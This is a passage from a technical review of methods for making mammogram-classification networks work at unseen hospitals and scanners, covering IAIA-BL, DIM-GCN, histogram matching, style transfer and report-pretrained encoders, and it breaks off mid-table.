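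The details of $B$ are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues take its calculation from Chen and colleagues in the 2022 version of the paper, but refer to their own earlier model, DAE-GCN, in the 2023 version.

### IAIA-BL at Emory and iCAD

Moffett and colleagues tested whether attribute guidance helps at a new site. They applied IAIA-BL, as trained at Duke, to 103 images from Emory and 425 from iCAD. For comparison, they tested a ProtoPNet, which has prototypes but no fine-annotation loss, and an ordinary VGG-16, both trained on the same Duke images.

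| Measure | Network | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin | IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Activation precision | IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| AUC for malignancy | IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | – |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | – |
| | VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |

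The activation precision for VGG-16 comes from GradCAM++, which estimates after the fact which pixels influenced a prediction. The iCAD margin AUCs measure only the distinction between spiculated and non-spiculated margins. An AUC for malignancy would mean little on the iCAD data because only two of the masses were benign.

All three networks became much worse at classifying margins. At Emory, IAIA-BL's AUC was 0.73 for spiculated margins, 0.66 for circumscribed ones and 0.50 for indistinct ones, which is no better than chance. Yet the model's strongest responses stayed almost entirely on the lesion at every site.

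The AUC for malignancy was lower at Emory than at Duke for all three networks, by 0.10 for IAIA-BL, 0.08 for VGG-16 and 0.19 for ProtoPNet. These drops are uncertain because each network's confidence intervals for the two sites overlap. In one passage, Moffett and colleagues give IAIA-BL's AUC at Emory as 0.84, with the same interval as at Duke. This is probably a copying error, because they give 0.74 when comparing the sites, and only 0.74 is consistent with the average drop of 0.12 they report for the three networks.

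The fine-annotation loss may have helped, since IAIA-BL's performance dropped less than ProtoPNet's. But the two networks also differ in how they average similarities, and the Emory images include only 27 cancers. VGG-16, which has neither guidance nor a bottleneck, had the highest AUC for malignancy at Emory.

IAIA-BL's threshold transferred badly too. Moffett and colleagues chose each network's threshold so that the network missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL caught 26 of the 27 cancers but flagged 65 of the 76 benign images, so its specificity fell from 57% to 14%. VGG-16 also caught 26 cancers but flagged 43 benign images.

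A network can therefore respond to the right part of an image and still misclassify what is there. Moffett and colleagues conclude that background confounding can't explain IAIA-BL's failure, because the model's activation precision stayed high. They expected that guiding the model towards the relevant pixels would protect against all five of Castro's kinds of shift, but found that it wasn't enough.

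Activation precision is a weaker test than this conclusion suggests. Each position in VGG-16's grid summarises a window covering most of the crop, so features from inside the box can still contain information about the tissue outside it. The scanner also affects how the lesion looks. If its software sharpens edges, it sharpens the margin of the mass, and a network that responds only to the margin will still respond to that change.

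The perfect score at Emory is also partly due to the looser boxes there. With a border of 100 pixels on each side, a square box 300 pixels wide fills 36% of the crop, and one 600 pixels wide fills 56%. Even random responses would have higher activation precision with the larger box.

Attribute guidance looks somewhat better when the training data come from several hospitals. Wang and colleagues trained IAIA-BL on three datasets at a time and tested it on the fourth. Its AUC for malignancy was 0.003 to 0.045 higher than ERM's on all four test datasets. They describe this version of IAIA-BL only briefly, so it is unclear how closely it matches the original or what fine annotations it had.

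### How far radiologists agree

Part of the drop in margin AUC may come from the labels rather than the network. Studies of radiologists usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree, and 0.5 when they agree on 70% of masses but would agree on 40% by chance.

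*BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006) reports agreement (kappa) of 0.48 for both the shape and margin of a mass, and 0.18 for its density. Barnett and colleagues cite other studies with values between 0.58 and 0.65 for margins.

Some cancers are especially hard to describe. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* (2024), two radiologists described 141 cases of a cancer that often grows without forming a clear mass. They agreed on the complete description in only 33 cases.

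IAIA-BL reached a kappa of 0.74 with the radiologist who labelled the Duke images, higher than radiologists usually reach with one another. Barnett and colleagues present this as a strength, but the same radiologist labelled the margins in both the training and test images, so the network may have learned that person's labelling habits as well as the appearance of margins.

A simple calculation shows how much labelling errors could matter. Suppose half of all masses are spiculated, and two radiologists each independently mislabel a random 15% of them. They agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of masses, which gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the published 0.48. A network that always recognised the true margin would have an AUC of 0.85 against either radiologist's labels. A network that reproduced all the first radiologist's labels, including the mistakes, would have an AUC of 0.745 against the second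 radiologist's labels.

A network could learn consistent habits but not random mistakes, so the real effect is probably between these figures. IAIA-BL's AUCs for spiculated margins were 0.73 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD, only slightly below that range. Disagreement between radiologists could therefore explain much of the drop for spiculated margins, though probably not the chance-level result for indistinct margins.

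The malignancy results support the same conclusion. IAIA-BL calculates the probability of cancer from its margin scores alone, and at Emory that probability had an AUC of 0.74 against biopsy results. The margin scores must therefore still have contained useful information, even where they did not match the local radiologists' labels. Moffett and colleagues also consider the malignancy results more reliable than the margin results.

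Disagreement can't explain the drop in the AUC for malignancy, however, because those labels came from biopsies at both sites. That drop is smaller and less certain, but it is better evidence that IAIA-BL itself did worse at Emory.

### Labels made for different purposes

People also record attributes for different reasons. Emory's margin labels come from routine reports. Where a woman had a diagnostic exam within six months of screening, Moffett and colleagues used the label from that exam, so the radiologist could have based it on extra views that IAIA-BL never received. At iCAD, people labelled images to train software, but they recorded only whether a margin was spiculated. The "not spiculated" group may include obscured and microlobulated margins, which were absent from IAIA-BL's training.

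The 2025 revision of the BI-RADS terms adds to the problem. A developer who combines old and new datasets has to translate between the two sets of terms, and some descriptions may have no exact equivalent.

Having several people label each mass should reduce random mistakes. In the DIM-GCN experiments, three senior doctors annotated the attributes for the three private hospitals' datasets, and a director checked them. But if the same doctors labelled all three datasets, as the description suggests, the labels are more consistent than if each hospital had labelled its own. The experiments would then contain less annotation shift than a developer would usually face.

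Radiologists may also agree more about how a lesion looks than about which term describes it. *Breast lesion shape and margin evaluation* (2018) compared expert readings of 40 images using both BI-RADS terms and numerical measures of shape, and concluded that the BI-RADS terms understate how much the readers agree. For example, two radiologists might draw nearly the same outline around a mass but disagree over whether to call it oval or irregular. If so, training a network on outlines instead of terms could avoid some of this disagreement.

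Similarly, readers can agree on how suspicious a lesion is while describing it differently. In *Accuracy of imaging of BI-RADS 4 subcategorizations in breast lesion diagnosis*, the two readers had an overall weighted kappa of 0.79, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, but they differed significantly on shape and borders. This matters more for a bottleneck, where a poorly defined attribute directly affects the diagnosis, than for multi-task learning, where the diagnosis can also use other features.

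### The cost of annotation

Attribute labels are expensive because someone with specialist training has to examine every mass. They are also scarce in existing data. EMBED contains hundreds of thousands of exams, but only 103 images from 58 women remained after Moffett and colleagues selected biopsied masses with a usable box and one of the three margin labels, and applied their other criteria.

The fine annotations for IAIA-BL show that a few detailed labels can help a lot. According to Moffett and colleagues, only 15 of the 516 images had them, five for each type of margin. Barnett and colleagues give the number as 30, but a radiologist could draw either number in a short time. Moffett and colleagues suggest adding the same loss to other networks that produce a map of their responses. They warn that doing so could create false confidence if the map is only estimated afterwards, as with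 GradCAM, because such a map may not show what the network used.

But the loss also used the ordinary boxes around the other training lesions, so those 15 images alone did not keep IAIA-BL's responses on the lesion. At the new sites, Emory and iCAD, activation precision measured only whether responses fell inside such a box. Moffett and colleagues did not test whether they fell on the relevant part of the margin there. A fairer test of the fine annotations would compare IAIA-BL with a version trained with only the boxes.

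Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoid manual attribute labels. They use GPT-4, a large language model, to list clinical concepts relevant to a diagnosis. A second model, trained to match images with text, scores how well each image fits each concept, and the diagnosis is based on those scores. Across eight medical image datasets, this method clearly outperformed standard image encoders on those with strong confounding. On mammograms, its performance would depend on whether the second model can recognise features as specific as a spiculated margin. Radiology reports are another source of clinical descriptions, since radiologists already describe every mass they report.

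## What the tests on held-out hospitals showed

DIM-GCN combines attribute labels with separate encoders for disease and hospital effects. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested it on crops around breast masses from four sources: DDSM and three private datasets from unnamed hospitals, probably in China. In each experiment, they trained on three sources, tested on the fourth, and averaged the AUCs over ten runs.

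| Method | Private 1 | Private 2 | Private 3 | DDSM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.822 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| DANN | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.813 | 0.816 |
| DIVA | 0.865 | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.813 | 0.818 |
| ICADx | 0.882 | 0.802 | 0.777 | 0.826 | 0.822 |
| ERM with attribute graph | 0.877 | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.830 | 0.835 |
| IRM | 0.889 | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
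| DIM-GCN | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.893 |

ICADx is an adversarial network from 2018 that also learns from shape and margin labels. "ERM with attribute graph" is an ordinary classifier plus a graph network, like DIM-GCN's, that predicts the attributes.

DIM-GCN had the highest AUC on all four test sets, leading the next-best model by 0.044 to 0.062. The largest lead was on DDSM, and Wang and colleagues report it in their summary as a 6.2% improvement. The 2023 version adds three more models for comparison, including IAIA-BL, but none of them had an average AUC above 0.815.

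### Better diagnosis and better transfer

A higher AUC at an unseen hospital can mean that a model transfers better or that it is better at diagnosing masses everywhere. Comparing the OOD results with in-distribution results, where each model was trained and tested on the same source, helps separate the two explanations. For the in-distribution test, Wang and colleagues used a version of DIM-GCN without the hospital-specific layers, since there was only one hospital. The table gives averages over the four sources.

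| Method | In-distribution | OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.840 | 0.774 | 0.066 |
| ICADx | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.047 |
| ERM with attribute graph | 0.875 | 0.835 | 0.040 |
| DIM-GCN | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.015 |

DIM-GCN beats ERM by 0.12 on the held-out hospitals. It already led by about 0.07 in-distribution, and the other 0.05 comes from its performance dropping less than ERM's on the held-out hospitals. More than half of the gain therefore comes from better diagnosis rather than better transfer.

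DIM-GCN's ranking errors increased proportionally less than ERM's, so its smaller drop isn't just a result of being closer to a perfect score. ERM ranked 16% of malignant–benign pairs wrongly in-distribution and 23% at unseen hospitals, an increase of about two fifths. For DIM-GCN, the share rose from 9.2% to 10.7%, an increase of about one sixth.

The amount of training data may not explain the difference either. Wang and colleagues write that they kept all the training sets the same size. Taken literally, this means no model trained on more than 565 masses, the number available in the smallest training set.

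Another result, harder to interpret, is that training DIM-GCN on a hospital's own images gave no advantage at that hospital. When the model trained on all three private datasets, its AUC on new patients from the first was 0.939. When DDSM replaced the first dataset in training, so that the hospital was unseen, the AUC was 0.948. The same kind of replacement raised the AUC from 0.852 to 0.858 on the third dataset and left it at 0.874 on the second.

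This could be because DIM-GCN ignores hospital effects almost completely, or because the hospitals' images were not very different to begin with. Differences of less than 0.01 could also easily be chance. The missing comparison is ERM trained on the same three private datasets and tested on new patients from each of them. If ERM also did no better at familiar hospitals than at new ones, we could conclude little about DIM-GCN from this result.

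### Which parts account for the gain

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, testing versions of DIM-GCN with some parts missing. Here are the average OOD AUCs as the parts are added one by one.

| Version | Average AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.774 | |
| + attribute graph | 0.835 | +0.061 |
| + reconstruction of the image | 0.854 | +0.020 |
| + irrelevant encoder with hospital-specific layers | 0.878 | +0.024 |
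| + separate microscopic features | 0.886 | +0.008 |
| + variance term | 0.893 | +0.007 |

By this count, attributes account for half of the gain. About half of their contribution was possible without a graph, since ordinary multi-task outputs for the attributes reached 0.805. The graph added another 0.03, which may come partly from its two extra nodes for "benign" and "malignant".

The gain credited to each component depends on the order in which the components are added. A version with reconstruction and hospital-specific layers but no attributes reached an AUC of 0.857, and adding the attribute graph raised that by only 0.021. The attributes and the rest of the model therefore seem to provide some of the same benefit. A developer without attribute labels could apparently keep about 70% of the gain.

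The attribute labels also affect the comparison with IRM, because neither IRM nor the other domain generalisation methods in the test had them. The rival methods that did use attributes made no special use of the hospital labels. Without attributes, DIM-GCN's lead over IRM shrinks from 0.057 to 0.021, and nobody tested IRM with an attribute graph.

The central idea of DIM-GCN is to train the model using labels for which hospital each image came from. Two versions with an irrelevant encoder test this directly. The version whose encoder treats all hospitals alike averaged 0.869, and the version whose encoder has separate normalisation layers for each hospital averaged 0.886. The variance term also uses hospital labels and adds another 0.007. Together, the parts that use hospital labels account for 0.024 of the total gain over ERM, or a fifth, and the rest comes from parts that don't need them.

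The effect of the hospital-specific layers looks real, though small. When Wang and colleagues replaced only some of the normalisation layers, the average AUC rose with the share replaced, from 0.871 with one layer to 0.877 with a third, 0.886 with half and 0.891 with two thirds. The exact design seems to matter little, since giving each hospital its own complete encoder also reached 0.891.

In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues dropped the variance term from both the loss and the ablation table. In the 2022 ablation, the model without that term had AUCs of 0.941, 0.867, 0.849 and 0.887, which are probably the right figures for the model the 2023 version describes. The AUCs printed in the 2023 version are only slightly higher, but a reader of its ablation table would credit the 0.007 difference to the other parts.

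### Predicting the attributes at unseen hospitals

The attribute branch can guide training and also describe a mass. Wang and colleagues measured how accurately it predicted shape and margin on images from the unseen source.

| Method | Private 1 | Private 2 | Private 3 | DDSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with multi-task outputs | 0.618 | 0.560 | 0.596 | 0.662 |
| ICADx | 0.743 | 0.647 | 0.612 | 0.739 |
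| ERM with attribute graph | 0.827 | 0.795 | 0.748 | 0.842 |
| DIM-GCN | 0.914 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.934 |

Neither version of the paper defines this accuracy, so it is hard to judge. If it counts all ten yes/no attributes equally, always answering "no" would be right about 60% of the time, because a typical mass has one of three shapes, one of three margins and one attribute from each of the two remaining pairs. The multi-task outputs would then be close to useless as descriptions. But they raised the average AUC for malignancy by 0.03, which would be odd if they had learned nothing about shape and margin. The accuracy may measure something stricter, such as choosing the right shape and margin.

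DIM-GCN's accuracy was highest on DDSM, at 93%. This is surprising under either definition, because different radiologists labelled DDSM, so annotation shift should make it the hardest test. By contrast, IAIA-BL got much worse at classifying margins at new sites in the tests by Moffett and colleagues. The two other methods without adversarial training also did best on DDSM, so its masses may be easier to describe.

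### How much 70 masses can show

The test splits are small, with 83, 105 and 70 masses from the three private datasets and 147 from DDSM. Averaging ten runs removes much of the random variation from training, but not the variation from which masses ended up in the test set. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or spread between runs.

A standard approximation gives the missing uncertainty. For an AUC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ malignant and $n_0$ benign cases, the squared standard error is

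$$\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}$$

with $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. Here $Q_1$ estimates the probability that two random malignant cases both score higher than a random benign one, and $Q_2$ the probability that a random malignant case scores higher than two random benign ones.

Take the third private dataset, where DIM-GCN's AUC was 0.858, and suppose that 35 of the 70 masses were malignant. Then $Q_1$ is 0.751, $Q_2$ is 0.792 and $A^2$ is 0.736, so the squared standard error is

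$$\frac{0.122+34\times0.015+34\times0.056}{1{,}225}\approx0.0021$$

The AUC of 0.858 has a standard error of 0.046, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.95. The best competing method's AUC of 0.804 is well inside that interval.

Assuming balanced classes is reasonable for DDSM, whose published test list has 39 patients with cancer and 36 without. The balance in the private test sets is unknown.

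The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 70 masses came from only 34 patients, and two images of the same mass provide less information than images of two different masses. In the worst case, where the second image adds no information, the interval widens to ± 0.13. But it's not completely clear that the OOD tests used only these splits. If they used all 705 masses from that hospital, the interval would be about ± 0.03.

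Averaging over four test sets reduces the uncertainty. By the same formula, DIM-GCN's average lead over ERM is 0.12 ± 0.06, so it very probably did better than this version of ERM. Its lead over IRM, 0.057 ± 0.05, is much less certain. Both intervals assume that the two models' errors are independent. The models scored the same masses, which should make the comparison more precise, but the repeated images of each patient make it less precise.

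The smaller gains in the ablation are far below these margins. For example, the variance term added 0.005 to 0.009 on each of the four test sets. Because it helped on all four, the effect may be real for these masses, but it is too small to show that the term would help on other masses.

### A weak version of ordinary training

In the 2023 comparison, all twelve other methods beat ERM on all four test sets. This is unusual, because several methods did worse than ERM in the tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Chen and colleagues.

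EFDMix, which mixes the feature statistics of different images during training, was one of the methods that did worse than plain training in Chen and colleagues' tests. It averaged 72.8% accuracy on unseen hospitals, compared with 74.3% for plain training. Wang and colleagues tested the same technique under the name EFDM, and it beat their ERM by 0.035 in average AUC. The two studies used different measures and images, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they fit the suspicion that Wang and colleagues' ERM was weak.

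Several things may have weakened ERM. Neither version mentions starting from a pretrained encoder, which would matter a lot with so few images. The only image variation they describe is a random horizontal flip. They also don't explain how they chose the settings for each method. If ERM was undertrained or overfitted, almost any additional training signal would have helped it, including the task of rebuilding the image. A stronger ERM would probably have reduced DIM-GCN's lead, but we can't know by how much.

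### Why IRM did well here and badly on whole images

Of the domain generalisation methods, IRM was second only to DIM-GCN on all four of these test sets. But when Vo and colleagues tested IRM on whole mammograms in 2025, it had the lowest AUC on every dataset, even with the same ResNet34 encoder.

The most obvious difference is that a network has to find the lesion in a whole mammogram but not in a crop. A penalty that hinders learning, as Vo and colleagues suspect IRM's did, would do more damage on this harder task.

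Cancer rates could also partly explain the results. Real signs of disease meet IRM's condition only if cancer is about equally common in each training dataset. The DDSM test patients are almost evenly divided between cancer and benign findings. If the private datasets are similarly balanced, IRM would have penalised shape and margin very little. Cancer rates probably differ more among the five public datasets that Vo and colleagues pooled.

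But some of IRM's apparent success may have nothing to do with its penalty. When Vo and colleagues switched off the penalty in their IRM program, its AUCs with ResNet34 were 0.088 and 0.115 lower than their ordinary ERM program's on the two unseen datasets. Both differences are larger than IRM's 0.062 lead over ERM in the DIM-GCN experiments. Wang and colleagues used separately published code for the two methods and don't report IRM with its penalty set to zero, so the lead could come from a different learning rate, a different weighting of the hospitals or some other detail of the code.

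The variance term also penalizes differences between hospitals. Wang and colleagues added it to their own ERM network, so both versions presumably used the same code. It raised the average AUC by only 0.009, although its low weight may be partly responsible.

The most likely explanation is that the first experiment was unfair to IRM and the second was unfair to ERM. Vo and colleagues tested an IRM network that had failed to train, and Wang and colleagues compared IRM with a weak ERM model. Neither result is good evidence about how a well-trained IRM network performs on mammograms.

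### No replication so far

DIM-GCN and DarMo appear to have no independent replications and no public code. Vo and colleagues cite DIM-GCN as an example of invariant learning on lesion crops but didn't test it, and Chen and colleagues didn't include it among the methods they compared with their own. Their method gained 3.8 points of accuracy on whole images, which can't be compared directly with a gain in AUC on crops but suggests that large improvements are not easy to get.

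An exact replication would need the three private datasets, but the list of DDSM test patients is public, so other researchers can at least test on the same cases. They could also run a similar experiment on public data, because DDSM, EMBED and the Egyptian CDD-CESM all have pathology results and labels for the shape and margin of masses. Holding one out for testing would leave only two for training, but DIM-GCN did almost as well on DDSM with two private datasets as with three. The most useful addition would be an ERM network with a pretrained encoder, stronger image variation and the same attribute labels.

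## More varied images and broader pretraining

DIM-GCN is designed to keep hospital effects out of the features that reach the classifier. An alternative is to change the images instead. Developers can convert every image to one common look, or train on so many different looks that none reliably indicates the diagnosis. They can also start from an encoder pretrained on a much larger collection.

The simplest way to get varied images is to collect them from several makes of scanner, which helped in Hickman's density experiment. A developer who has images from only one or two makes has to imitate those from the others.

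### Histogram matching

A histogram counts how many pixels in an image have each brightness. Histogram matching changes the brightnesses in a source image until its histogram resembles that of a reference image, such as one from another manufacturer. Suppose each image contains ten pixels of breast tissue. In the source image, five have a brightness of 40, three of 60 and two of 80. In the reference image, five have a brightness of 50, three of 100 and two of 150.

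| Share of pixels at or below this brightness | Source | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 |
| 80% | 60 | 100 |
| 100% | 80 | 150 |

The software replaces each source brightness with the reference brightness in the same row, so 40 becomes 50, 60 becomes 100 and 80 becomes 150. No pixel moves, and a pixel that was brighter than another never becomes darker than it, so the outline of a mass stays in place.

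The black background around the breast can distort this calculation. Suppose the source also has 10 black pixels and the reference has 30. Black pixels and pixels with value 40 now make up 75% of the source, while black pixels alone make up 75% of the reference. Matching the whole images would turn every 40 into black and erase half of the breast.

Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, therefore match only the breast area. They also blend the result with the original. If $T(p)$ is the matched value of a pixel with brightness $p$, the new value is

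$$\alpha\,T(p)+(1-\alpha)\,p$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the pixel with an original brightness of 60 changes to 80 instead of 100. Pan and colleagues make four versions of each training case, with $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They pick the reference at random from the other of their two datasets and use the same image for both views of a breast.

The paper's two new datasets are BreastMammo (447 patients) and DenseMammo (620 patients). Pan and colleagues trained a density classifier on both and tested it on two outside datasets. Histogram matching raised the AUC from 0.835 to 0.864 on TNMammo and from 0.817 to 0.861 on LUMINA. Networks of the same type had AUCs of 0.955 and 0.983 on new patients from the two training datasets, so matching closed between a fifth and a third of the gap to those scores. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how radiologists grade density, which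 changing the images cannot fix.

Two other ways of varying style gave smaller or less consistent gains. MixStyle blends the mean and spread of the network's internal features between images in a batch, and Pan and colleagues suspect that this damages the fine texture that distinguishes one breast density from another. Fourier methods replace an image's gradual variations in brightness with those of another image. These methods process the whole rectangular image, so the black background affects the result, and artefacts remained in the breast even after Pan and colleagues reset the background to black.

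Histogram matching can also distort information about the breast itself, since a dense breast has more bright pixels than a fatty one. If the reference image is chosen at random, an image of a fatty breast can receive the histogram of a dense breast and keep the label "fatty". That may push the classifier to rely on how the tissue is arranged, which could be why the method helps, but it also weakens a real sign of density.

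For cancer classification, the danger is lost contrast. If the software matched the images in the opposite direction, a mass with a pixel value of 150 on a background of 100 would become a mass of 80 on a background of 60. A faint mass could become indistinguishable from the tissue around it while the image kept the label "malignant". Calcifications could also lose contrast, because they are among the brightest pixels in an image, and matching them to a reference without calcifications could make them only as bright as ordinary dense tissue. Pan and colleagues tested the method on outside data only for density, so their results don't show how often this happens.

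### Training on a single source

*DIFLF*, a 2025 method, is designed for developers who have only one dataset and so cannot imitate the images of a second scanner. It makes two versions of each mammogram in new styles, each with its own random change in brightness and contrast. It then splits the features into content, which should be the same in every domain, and style, which should differ. It therefore combines varied images with the kind of feature separation that DIM-GCN attempts.

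The classifier trained on one private dataset and had an AUC of 0.928 on a second private dataset with similar images. Its AUC was 0.893 on INbreast and 0.710 on MIAS, an old collection of scanned film. Simple brightness changes are unlikely to erase a mass unless they are extreme, but they can't reproduce everything that a different detector or film does to an image. The low AUC on MIAS is consistent with that limitation.

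### Style transfer and contrastive training

A neural network can learn a more realistic conversion between scanners. *Domain generalization for mammographic image analysis with contrastive learning* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses CycleGAN, which doesn't need images of the same breast from both machines. One network converts GE images to the Hologic look, for example, and a second converts them back. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish converted images from real Hologic ones. Training favours conversions that the discriminator classifies as real, and penalises any difference between the original image and the version converted to the Hologic look and back.

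Li and colleagues use the converted images for contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without diagnosis labels. Two versions of one image form a positive pair, and the encoder should give them similar features. Images of other patients should get different features. If $u$ and $v$ are the features of a positive pair, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,v)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(u,v_k)/\tau}}$$

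where the sum runs over $v$ and the images of other patients, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Take $\tau=0.5$ and two other patients. If the similarity is 0.9 for the true partner and 0.1 for each of the others, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities are 0.1, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10.

Ordinary contrastive learning makes pairs by cropping, rotating and changing the brightness of an image. Li and colleagues pair images of the same breast in two scanner styles, or in a blend of two, so the encoder can lower its loss by giving less weight to style. They also pair the CC and MLO views of each breast. Their method, MSVCL+, was trained on 24,000 unlabelled images from GE, United Imaging and Hologic machines, and then on 600 labelled images from each make. The test sets had 100 images from each source, including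 the unseen sources, which were Siemens machines, INbreast and DDSM.

| Task (average score, %) | Seen makes, ordinary contrastive | Seen makes, MSVCL+ | Unseen sources, ordinary contrastive | Unseen sources, MSVCL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding masses | 88.3 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| Matching a mass across views | 80.0 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 92.9 |
| BI-RADS category of a mass | 87.4 | 89.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
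| Dense or not dense | 91.7 | 92.0 | 76.3 | 84.3 |

On three of the four tasks, the gain was larger on the unseen sources than on the seen makes, which suggests better transfer rather than just a better network. The numbers are small, though. The density gain is 24 more correct images out of 300, and the lead over the best rival method, which also generates images in new styles, is only 7 images. The BI-RADS results cover just two unseen sources because Li and colleagues had no BI-RADS scores for DDSM. They did not test cancer diagnosis.

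CycleGAN could alter a lesion without any warning. The discriminator checks only whether an image looks like a typical Hologic image, so if masses are more common in the Hologic images, adding one can help a converted image pass this check. Converting the image back and comparing it with the original is a weak safeguard, because the first network can leave a faint trace of the original in the converted image, and the second can use that trace to reconstruct the original.

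The damage depends on how the developer uses the image. In ordinary training, a cancer image that has lost its mass becomes a mislabelled example, and a few of these may do little harm. In contrastive training, the pair consists of one image with a mass and one without, and the loss falls if the encoder gives both the same features, so the encoder learns to ignore masses. Li and colleagues show examples of converted images but don't measure whether the masses in them survived.

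### The same breast on another scanner

*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator that better preserves the original image. The generator produces a counterfactual image showing how a mammogram would have looked if another scanner had taken it. It is a variational auto-encoder whose decoder receives the scanner's name and the latent variables $z$.

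To make a counterfactual, the software infers $z$ from the real image $x$, changes the name of the scanner and decodes again. The decoder's prediction $\mu$ misses some fine detail, so the software measures what it missed and puts it back. In this model the pixel noise has a fixed size, and the calculation reduces to

$$\tilde x = x+\mu(z,\text{new scanner})-\mu(z,\text{old scanner})$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder predicts 0.60 for the old scanner and 0.45 for the new one. The counterfactual pixel is 0.47. A tiny calcification that the decoder fails to reproduce for either scanner therefore stays in the image.

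This is close to showing a mass from one hospital in the image style of another, a swap that would have tested DIM-GCN's separation. Here, however, the separation happens in the image generator, and the diagnostic network that follows can have any design.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained the generator and the encoders on EMBED images from five scanner models, one of which supplied about 90% of EMBED. They compared three encoders. SimCLR used ordinary contrastive learning. SimCLR+ also trained on the generator's counterfactuals but treated them as unrelated images. CF-SimCLR paired each real image with its counterfactual.

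The task was to predict breast density. CF-SimCLR usually did best, mainly on the rarer scanners and when labels were few. On VinDr-Mammo, which none of the encoders had trained on, its AUC with 560 to 1,121 labelled images was 0.04 to 0.06 higher than SimCLR's. With many more labels, the differences mostly disappeared. CF-SimCLR also beat SimCLR+, which had trained on the same images, so the benefit came from the pairing and not simply from more data. The approach also worked with DINOv2, a method in which one network learns to match another's features for different crops of the same image.

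Roschewitz and colleagues then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the scanner from each encoder's features. Its accuracy, averaged over scanners, was 85% for SimCLR, 87% for SimCLR+ and 68% for CF-SimCLR. Guessing would give at most 20%. The pairing removed some information about the scanner, but much of it remained.

The quality of the counterfactuals had a limited effect on the results. Images from a briefly trained generator fooled a scanner classifier 49% of the time, but still gave results as good as SimCLR's or better. The main generator reached 77%, and a version with extra training reached 96%. The extra training raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.04 on the rarest scanner but had little effect on some others.

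Preserving the breast matters more, because the encoder learns to discard anything that differs within a pair. Roschewitz and colleagues checked that the image stayed almost unchanged when they kept the scanner's name, and that it returned almost to the original when they changed the name and then changed it back. Neither check tests specifically whether lesions are preserved. The images were also only 224 by 192 pixels, too small to show many calcifications.

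A subtler error could come from differences between patients. The generator is told only which scanner took each image. If one machine was used at a clinic where more women had dense breasts, the generator could learn to associate dense tissue with that machine and add it to every counterfactual in that machine's style. The same could happen with masses if one machine took most of the diagnostic exams.

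### Learning from radiology reports

Contrastive training can also pair images with text. One encoder turns a mammogram into features, another does the same for its report, and training brings the image's features closer to those of its own report and away from those of other patients' reports. *Mammo-CLIP* (Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues, 2024) was the first model pretrained on a large number of screening mammograms and their reports. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients at four American institutions.

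Training an image encoder to match mammograms with their radiology reports resembles using clinical attributes as extra labels. A report may mention a mass, its margin and any calcifications, but it rarely describes how the scanner affects the image's appearance. To find the right report, the encoder has to represent what the radiologist wrote about. Hospitals already have the reports, so nobody needs to annotate the images.

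Reports can still reveal the hospital. In the Mammo-FM data, they average 32 words at Boston University and 47 at the University of Pittsburgh. For EMBED, software generated sentences from recorded attributes, using a radiologist's templates. If a batch contains 16 image–report pairs from each of two hospitals, an encoder that recognises only the hospital narrows the possible matches for each image from 32 reports to 16, which lowers the loss by 0.69. Training on reports from several hospitals may therefore encourage an encoder to keep information about the hospital.

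Mammo-FM's training data are also less varied than their size suggests. Hologic machines took the images of about 97% of the Pittsburgh patients and 94% of those at the Mayo Clinic, the largest contributor. Mammo-FM's higher resolution is a more certain advantage. It works on images of 1,520 by 912 pixels, while many general medical encoders need images shrunk to a few hundred pixels per side.

### Fifteen encoders on fifteen datasets

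The 2026 benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues is the broadest comparison of pretrained encoders on mammograms. It covers 15 public datasets from 12 countries or regions. They kept the encoders fixed and trained linear classifiers on top, each on a single dataset: VinDr-Mammo for BI-RADS category, EMBED for density, and the Australian part of the public RSNA challenge dataset for cancer. The table gives the average AUC on the other datasets that had suitable labels.

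| Encoder | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Ordinary photographs | 0.614 | 0.840 | 0.618 |
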